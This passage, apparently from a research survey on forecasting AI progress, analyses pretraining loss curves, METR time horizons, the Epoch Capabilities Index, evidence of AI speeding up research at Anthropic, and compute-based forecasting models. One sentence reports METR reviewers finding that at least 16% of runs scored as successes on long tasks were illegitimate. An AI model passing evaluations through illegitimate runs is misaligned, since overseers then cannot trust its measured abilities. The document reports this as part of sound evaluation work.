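Evidence from before the break supports gw. In October 2025, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argued that pretraining had paused rather than stopped. GPT-4.5 had disappointed OpenAI, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier generations. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would occupy at least 200,000 chips, when OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and also needed them for customers and experiments. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to the old scaling trend.

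GPT-4.5 also shows that part of the fall in loss in 2026 was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached. According to Mowshowitz, this larger model from February 2025 had a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. However, OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.5 worth building on.

A rough calculation also suggests that progress since GPT-4 has not been faster than the input trends implied. In the 2020 experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute cut loss by about 11%. At that rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 40 times as much effective compute. Spread over the roughly three and a half years between the two models, that is less than threefold growth a year, well below the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues assume. The constants come from small models and web text, and the answer changes if the loss has a floor close to today's values. With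 a floor of 0.65, and each tenfold increase in compute closing 29% of the gap to that floor, as in Chinchilla's formula, the same fall would take about 300 times the effective compute. That is fivefold growth a year, still below tenfold.

At the pace since February 2026, a model's loss would fall from 0.80 to about 0.64 in a year, which by the 2020 figures would require around 70 times as much effective compute. A developer might manage this pace for a few months by using idle chips and unused ideas at the same time. Sustaining it while compute grew four- or fivefold a year would require algorithms to become at least 14 times as efficient every year, far more than most estimates of algorithmic progress at the frontier.

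OpenAI's explanation largely agrees with gw's. In a footnote to his post, Pachocki attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Outsiders can't check how much each factor contributed. Pachocki expects automation's share to grow. He argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI systems that search for them could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

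The series alone can't show how much AI has already sped up research. METR studied this separately at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

More data could help distinguish between these explanations. If researchers knew each model's training compute, they could plot loss against compute instead of time. The 2026 models should lie near the curve through the earlier models if delayed scaling explains the break, and below it if better methods do. Training models with the 2023 and 2026 recipes on the same modest amount of compute would directly measure the gain from methods, at least at that scale. Losses per character on several kinds of text would show whether the progress extends beyond OpenAI's code. The next few models will also provide evidence, because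 loss should fall more slowly after a one-time catch-up.

Even if delayed scaling explains the lower loss, whatever abilities come with a loss of 0.76 have arrived earlier than the plateau suggested. But the 2026 slope would then be a poor guide to 2027.

### What a lower loss means

Even a perfectly measured loss curve would not show how much capability each drop in loss adds. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. A fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.91 is the same size as one from 0.78 to 0.70, but the two may not bring the same gain in skill.

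Pachocki expects that as models approach the unknown floor for this code, loss will fall more slowly, but each small reduction will bring a larger gain in ability. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would close about 38% of the remaining gap if the floor were 0.60, but 13% if it were 0.30. A flattening curve could therefore reflect either weaker progress or a model that is running out of predictable structure to learn.

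Comparing developers is harder still. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that companies' scores are not directly comparable. The companies use different test sets, training data and tokenizers. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low loss does not prove accuracy. This is a fair point, because a model that predicts human text well also has to predict the mistakes in it.

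These objections matter less for a trend within one company, but even there loss and measured ability can diverge. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist traced each company's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while its pretraining loss was on the plateau. The rise in Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's loss would have missed the first acceleration, and might then have mistaken the 2026 drop in loss for the start of faster progress.

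Loss and benchmark scores need not conflict. Loss measures the result of pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pachocki treats these later stages as ways of drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. GPT-4 fits this view, since its skill at step-by-step reasoning led OpenAI to develop the reasoning models. But drawing out those abilities took well over a year, so even someone who knew when the loss would reach a certain level could not have predicted when they would appear.

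### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer who led the 2020 scaling experiments, gave the company's answer in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time beside OpenAI's, and discussed the trend in loss together with the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Loss falls over time at both companies.

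A second curve makes it less likely that the long-run decline is specific to OpenAI's code or accounting. It isn't enough to confirm the size of OpenAI's break, because the two companies' slopes may differ because of their test data as well as their research. Scoring both companies' models per character on the same public test set would make the comparison far more useful.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. This independence makes loss a cleaner measure of pretraining progress than a benchmark score, which developers can raise in many other ways. But it also means that two models with equal losses may differ greatly in the coding skill that an automated coder would need.

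Pachocki and Kaplan both discuss using loss as a basis for pacing development. Pachocki proposes common limits that companies would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for such a limit, and that a complete system would have to mitigate them.

### How the assumed rate changes a date

Suppose that a developer has a model with a loss of 0.732 and a forecaster wants to know when its successors will reach 0.70, the upper end of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. The remaining fall is 0.032. At the rate before February 2026, it would take

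0.032 / 0.022 ≈ 1.45 years

or about 17 months. At the rate since then, it would take

0.032 / 0.156 ≈ 0.21 years

or about two and a half months. The table adds a third rate, the average since GPT-4. This would be the natural choice for someone who accepts gw's explanation, because it counts the plateau and the catch-up as parts of one longer process.

| Assumed rate | Fall in loss per year | From 0.732 to 0.70 | From 0.732 to 0.68 |
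|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 17 months | 28 months |
| Average from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | About 0.04 | 10 months | 16 months |
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The choice of rate affects the forecast date much more than errors in the starting value do. If the true starting loss were 0.742, the first forecast would move by about five and a half months and the last by about three weeks. Switching from one rate to the other moves the date by 15 months. These results all depend on where a forecaster places one bend in a series of 13 points.

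None of these rates can hold indefinitely. At 0.156 a year, a loss of 0.732 would reach zero in less than five years, which is impossible. Under the loss formula, each equal reduction in loss takes more compute than the last, so loss falls in a straight line only if effective compute grows faster and faster. The steepest rate may work for forecasting a few months ahead, while OpenAI still has unused chips and ideas. Over several years, a forecaster would do better to project compute and algorithmic efficiency and calculate the loss from them.

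## Measured capability over time

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are the best-known series that track AI capability directly over time. In late 2026, such series became central to a dispute about whether AI was already speeding up AI research.

### From human working time to a time horizon

A single benchmark rarely supports a long trend, because models soon master it and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones. METR instead rates tasks by how long they take people. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR's original study combined three sets of tasks so that one chart could cover both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. The easiest set had 66 one-step software tasks that take a developer 1 to 30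 seconds. The hardest set, RE-Bench, has problems that occupy most experts for eight hours.

METR has each model attempt the tasks, then fits an S-curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, so it is always shorter.

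METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises it, put the time horizons of the best public models of February and March 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. Those two points imply a β of two thirds. The table extends the curve to higher success rates.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.5 hours |
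| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 99% | 44 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and a few faulty tasks could change them a lot. But they show why a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can take over a programmer's day. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so requiring 80% success delays a forecast by roughly three doubling times.

Individual models can depart from this pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but its 27-minute horizon at 80% success was about the same as that of older models.

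### Doubling times, and the end of the scale

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR was fairly confident only that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year, or 2-fold to 16-fold annual growth.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks and dropping some old ones. Most estimates for individual models stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the recent trend became steeper.

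| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original suite | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2019, enlarged suite | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, enlarged suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, enlarged suite | 89 days | 17-fold |

Soon afterwards the best models became too capable for the suite to measure well. METR first reported a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected it to about 12. The suite had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Locating the midpoint of the fitted curve requires failures as well as successes, and so few failures were left that the interval for the best public models ran from 5 to 61 hours. Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration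 in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

On METR's chart, the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. METR's *Updates* lists no new time horizons between June and early November 2026.

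Estimates of the 80% horizon have remained more precise, because it falls among shorter tasks and the suite has many of those. Its interval in the *Frontier Risk Report* ran from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, a factor of about 3, compared with a factor of 12 for the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

The ECI avoids human task times. Epoch AI assumes that every model has one level of capability, C, and every benchmark one level of difficulty, D, and that a model's expected score is

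score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models need not have taken the same tests. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling model and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model links the other two.

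Only differences on this scale are meaningful, because adding ten points to every C and every D would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI scored GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167. The frontier has risen by 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate.

Technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb for converting between ECI scores and METR's time horizons, in which a gain of about five ECI points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If ECI rose 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The rule is based on models within the range of METR's suite, so using it to estimate horizons for stronger models assumes that the relation holds beyond what METR can measure.

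The index could also make progress look steadier than it is. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) points out that researchers design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and that developers may train models with existing benchmarks in mind. Either practice might make the index follow a straight line.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR published its findings on 5 November.

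It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered a true figure of 1.3 or 3 plausible. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

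The estimate had risen quickly. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. The steepest part of the curve therefore depends on models that outsiders cannot test.

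METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, AI assistance adds 0.8 times the old pace and other factors add 0.2, so without AI it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, AI's contribution would be about a quarter of the old pace, and if it were 3 times, 1.6 times the old pace.

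Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, which is about 100 pages long. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was contributing.

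METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, and it was willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also didn't expect to find a large effect. These facts make wishful interpretation less likely, but they don't make up for the missing data.

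### How much AI helps individual researchers

Individual employees' estimates of their productivity gains are large but hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup differs from the company's. In another METR survey, described in METR's *Featured Research*, 349 technical workers reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, which METR also doubted.

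The amount of code written is a firmer measure, but its relation to productivity is unclear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, and says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa argues that the figure still implies that the average researcher became more than twice as productive.

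Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in code output has two possible explanations. AI may have made coding at least 23 times faster while extra code was worth little, so researchers wrote only eight times as much and spent the time they saved on other work. Or AI may have sped up coding less, but extra code was valuable enough that researchers chose to write a lot more of it. Output would have risen more than eightfold if both the speed-up and the value of extra code had been large, and less if both had been small. Kwa finds a gain above twofold under standard economic assumptions, though others at METR disagree.

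Even if Kwa is right, the company would not necessarily progress twice as fast. Researchers who think and code faster still have to wait for experiments, which run on a limited supply of chips.

### One speed-up per company, or a feedback loop

The accelerations that nostalgebraist found at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025 suggest a different explanation. He thinks each laboratory sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning. If he is right, METR's baseline mostly covers Anthropic before that change, and the factor of two reflects Anthropic's late adoption of a method that OpenAI already had.

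METR's findings don't rule out this explanation. METR believes that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and Infobae lists an unusually slow baseline as one reason the acceleration may be overestimated. Steady growth in training compute doesn't rule it out either, since a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate.

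The public frontier also fits nostalgebraist's account fairly well. As the Alignment Forum commenter Matheus Popst points out, the ECI sped up in 2024, at least 18 months before AI tools gave researchers much help with coding. It then rose steadily until September 2026. If AI had been doubling the pace of research across the industry for a year, the ECI would probably have sped up again by then. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with stronger companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

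Mowshowitz replies that public scores hide the change in the rate of progress. He grants that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation.

dprkay tested the point by redrawing METR's chart with different lines. A jump at Mythos alone did not fit the data, in agreement with METR, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after Mythos, to allow for the delay before a better model speeds up research, gave 1.69. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

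Separating AI's share from other causes is even harder. dprkay estimates that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year, and notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Anthropic redacted another researcher's favoured explanation, revealing only that it did not involve AI.

The case for some acceleration at Anthropic is strong. AI is plausibly its main cause, but most of the evidence for that is not public. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should settle into a straight line, whereas a feedback loop should keep making the line steeper. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

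### Task horizons on real work

All of these scores come from tests. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared them with records of what AI does inside the companies that build it. In September, OpenAI had published monthly success rates from January to July for its own research tasks of different lengths, and it released a longer, more detailed series in November. Google DeepMind had published a similar chart, for a single period, with its Gemini Argon model.

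Naam calculates that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the models' tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. The original AI 2027 scenario overshot by a factor of more than 100.

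Much of this gap arises because METR's task times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem. Naam reports estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast, so a nine-hour task on METR's scale might take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour. The full factor of ten would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Real work is also less tidy than a benchmark. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the automatic tests.

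A constant gap only delays a forecast. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap adds about 20 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or the benchmark trend predicted. If that continued, adding a fixed delay to dates forecast from benchmarks would not correct them.

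The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than the evidence that it exists. It covers four months at one company, and Google's single chart can't show growth. The benchmark trend predicts only about one doubling in four months, which a change in the mix of tasks could hide. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and as models improve they probably delegate harder and vaguer work that takes the same number of hours. Success rates could then stay flat while the models became more useful. METR also lists evidence that AECI has at times understated the growth of real-world effects. Giving each new model the same set of real research tasks would provide stronger evidence than either record.

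Naam's data are still closer than METR's suite to the work an automated coder would have to do, since the threshold concerns all the programming at an AI company. They show that a model with a 16-hour benchmark horizon cannot reliably do two days of a researcher's work unsupervised.

### Images, driving and robots

METR's main suite consists of software tasks, and the ECI draws mostly on tests of text and code. METR has also examined nine other benchmarks covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, the use of ordinary computer programs and self-driving. It reports that time horizons in these fields grew at rates generally similar to the original seven-month doubling.

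This is useful evidence that progress extends beyond code, but it is little evidence of how far along each field is, because two fields can grow at the same rate while one is years behind the other. A forecaster of robots, or of a system that monitors crops and ports, needs a starting level from that field and can take at most the growth rate from software.

### What a straight line can hide

Many explanations can fit the same exponential trend equally well, because multiplying exponential trends together or raising them to a power gives another exponential. Suppose that time horizons grow 3.3-fold a year, compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold. One forecaster models the horizon as proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.86. Another uses effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency and grows tenfold a year, raised to the power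 of 0.52. Both formulas match past growth exactly, but if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the first forecaster would predict no further growth in the horizon and the second would predict 1.6-fold growth a year.

A break in the trend shows that the growth rate can change, and it offers some information about causes that a straight line does not. Its implications for a forecast depend on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that puts recent growth at tenfold a year, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This is the same budget limit that Ord describes, and Popst makes a similar argument. On this view, the slope since 2024 is a poor guide to the 2030s, and the older, slower one may be better.

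If AI assistance caused the second break, at Anthropic, even the steeper slope could underestimate future progress, because each generation of models would help build the next one faster. At 30 points a year, the 80% horizon would double every two months, assuming a point of AECI is equivalent to a point of ECI. But the newest slope is always estimated from the fewest models, and a forecaster who picks the break after seeing the data can easily mistake a run of good releases for a lasting change.

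The table shows how much these choices change the time until the 80% horizon reaches 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The starting point is either Mythos Preview's four hours on METR's tasks or Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI.

| Assumed doubling time | Starting from 4 hours | Starting from 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 38 months | 65 months |
| 131 days | 23 months | 40 months |
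| 89 days | 16 months | 27 months |

The waits range from 16 months to more than five years, even though they all use doubling times that METR measured and a success rate of 80%. If growth on real work is as slow as Naam believes, every wait in the right-hand column is too short.

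## Forecasting models that turn inputs into dates

Extending a capability trend shows when AI would cross a threshold if nothing changed. Forecasters build models that start from the inputs to explore cases that this method can't cover, such as a chip shortage or AI taking over more of the research. Each model combines growth rates for compute and algorithms with a threshold and a mechanism that links the growth rates to the threshold. There is historical data for the growth rates but not for the threshold, because nobody has yet built the system whose arrival date is being forecast.

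### The brain as a yardstick

The best-known early model comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020, and used biology to get a range of answers. The lowest is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to

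10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

The highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, counts the computation in animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. Cotra gave the lowest anchor 5% of the weight and the highest 10%. Three anchors in between got 65%. They are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network roughly as powerful as a brain.

Those three estimates differ in how much experience the network needs before it gets feedback on its performance. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run research projects might get it only after a month. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so training on month-long lessons takes about 2.6 million times as much compute as training on the same number of one-second lessons. The choice of lesson length affects the date more than any other choice in the model.

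Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy twice as much compute every two and a half years, and that algorithms would need half as much compute for the same performance every two to three years. From 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Together these assumptions make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition, AI that could automate much of AI research, and partly because training on short tasks seemed more likely to be enough.

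Of the three growth rates, only the one for hardware has held up well. Spending has kept growing much faster than 1.4-fold a year, and most estimates of algorithmic progress are at least threefold a year, compared with the 1.3- to 1.4-fold she assumed. A billionfold increase in effective compute takes 23 years at 2.5-fold yearly growth but only 9 years at tenfold.

The range of estimates for the threshold has narrowed much less with experience. Training GPT-4 used about 20 times the raw lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP without transforming the economy, so that figure was too low. Cotra had expected this and adjusted the lifetime anchor upwards because networks learn less efficiently than brains. The anchors that require far more compute than today's training runs remain untested.

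### A threshold from the loss formula

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach* (2023) derives a compute threshold from a model's loss, without reference to the brain. If a model can write scientific papers that a judge cannot tell from human ones, it can presumably do the intellectual work behind them. The compute needed to train such a model is an upper bound on the compute needed to automate that work, because a model might do good research in a recognisably inhuman style.

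The gap between a model's loss and the floor, L − E, measures how much evidence each token of human text gives, on average, that the model did not write it. An ideal judge who knows all the probabilities adds up this evidence and reaches odds of R to 1 after about

K = ln(R) / (L − E)

tokens. With the original constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, Chinchilla's gap is 0.25, so an ideal judge would need only about 19 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. People are much worse judges, and Epoch AI multiplies K by a slowdown factor to allow for this.

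The table illustrates how that factor affects the training compute required if the model has to fool the judge for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long paper. It compares an ideal judge with one who needs 50 times as much text, using the two sets of constants for the loss formula.

| Judge | Largest gap allowed | Compute with the original constants | Compute with Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
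| Ideal | 0.00046 | About 10^42 FLOP | About 10^38 FLOP |
| 50 times slower | 0.023 | About 5 × 10^30 FLOP | About 3 × 10^28 FLOP |

The threshold changes by a factor of billions or more with the choice of judge, and by a factor of more than 100 in the second row with the choice of constants. With a slow judge, the refitted constants put the threshold within the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030, while the original constants put it above that. With its 2023 default settings, the *Direct Approach* gave a median date in the 2030s.

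A small average gap doesn't guarantee competence either, because a proof with one fatal error may differ from a correct proof in only a few tokens. Pretraining loss can also understate competence, since it barely reflects the gains of reasoning models.

### When the threshold is unknown

An invented example separates the effect of the threshold from that of the growth rates. Suppose a capability needs a million times today's effective compute, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the wait is

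log(1,000,000) / log(15) ≈ 5.1 years

If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the wait is 6.9 years. The table shows the same calculation for thresholds a thousand times lower and a thousand times higher.

| Effective compute required, relative to today | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 million times | 5.1 years | 6.9 years |
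| 1 billion times | 7.7 years | 10.3 years |

Halving the yearly growth factor of compute adds less than two years in the middle row. Uncertainty about the threshold leaves a range of more than five years in the first column and almost seven in the second, and this range is modest compared with Cotra's anchors, which span 17 orders of magnitude. Better measurements of chip production or algorithmic progress would therefore do little to narrow such a forecast, unless growth slowed sharply before compute reached the threshold.

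### If compute growth slows

The second column assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that algorithmic progress depends on compute. They make METR's time horizon, Y, a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which use a separate amount of compute, E:

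dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, it follows that

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of (E + C)

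where ε is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. The growth rates here are logarithmic. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves, and the horizon's doubling time goes from 7 months to 14.

The forecast depends on ε staying constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models of different sizes share a training recipe. A single slope of about 0.45 fitted both families well, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Part of this levelling off disappeared when they accounted for some models having been trained on too little data for their size.

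For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

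In the invented example, if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the same assumption lengthens the wait from 6.9 years to about 9, because algorithms would improve only 1.9-fold a year.

Leaving human researchers out of the equation makes only a small difference. When the team added them, halving the growth rate of compute cut the growth rate of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Recent data are a bigger problem. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the fourfold yearly growth in OpenAI's chip capacity in 2024 and 2025 should have brought roughly fourfold yearly growth in time horizons. But on METR's enlarged suite, the time horizons of leading models have grown 17-fold a year since 2024. Reinforcement learning may have changed the relation between compute and time horizon, which would make the delays calculated from the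 equation less certain.

The model also assumes no acceleration from AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips, so it can't be used as evidence against such an acceleration.

### Investment that responds to progress

Whitfill and colleagues take spending from a company's plans, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, calculates it from the returns to automation. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute automates more kinds of task and provides more digital workers for each task. This raises economic output, part of which pays for further investment.

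*GATE* sets this investment at the level an imaginary planner would choose to maximise the value of present and future consumption. In the basic version, the planner knows how AI will develop. Real investors lack this knowledge and earn only part of the benefit of research that others can copy. Optional settings account for these two problems, and each setting reduces investment. Other settings slow the construction of new capacity and limit how well AI can replace people in production.

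*GATE* produces a set of paths for automation, investment and growth rather than a single date. Users set the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, and this remains the weak point. The idea of mapping compute to a share of tasks comes partly from Cotra's report, and adding economics doesn't make that mapping less uncertain. *GATE* also leaves out data and treats algorithmic progress as equally useful at every scale, so it can overstate how easy a compute-rich future is to reach.

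### What scaling alone could reach

Forecasters can avoid the threshold problem by choosing a year and asking what AI will be able to do then. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* does this by extrapolating trends in inputs and benchmark scores together. It forecasts that AI in 2030 will write complex scientific software from a description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. The main assumption is that benchmark progress will continue to translate into useful work. In mathematics the forecast already looks conservative, since Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in a single batch in 2026, many with formal proofs.

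Genewein and colleagues consider effective compute growing tenfold a year for ten years, a total factor of 10^10. For every copy of an AI system that developers can run today, they could then in principle run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people on Earth. If spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the computing cost of a fixed task to about a quarter each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Abilities that only a few companies can afford now could therefore spread worldwide even if the most advanced systems stopped improving.

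They consider separately whether scaling could produce superintelligence by making a system more intelligent or by running more copies of it. More compute makes an individual system more intelligent only if the system uses it well. Brute-force search fails on most hard problems, even in chess. But if developers already had AGI, millions or billions of copies working much faster than people might together amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a person. This route depends mainly on whether the supply of money, energy and chips can keep growing for long enough.

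The argument starts from AGI, but Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough to reach it. The missing abilities include learning continually after training and making reliable decisions in changing environments. Genewein and colleagues expect developers to achieve some of these by improving current methods rather than replacing them. A forecast that multiplies effective compute by ten every year up to AGI assumes that such improvements will arrive on time.

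### AI that speeds up AI research

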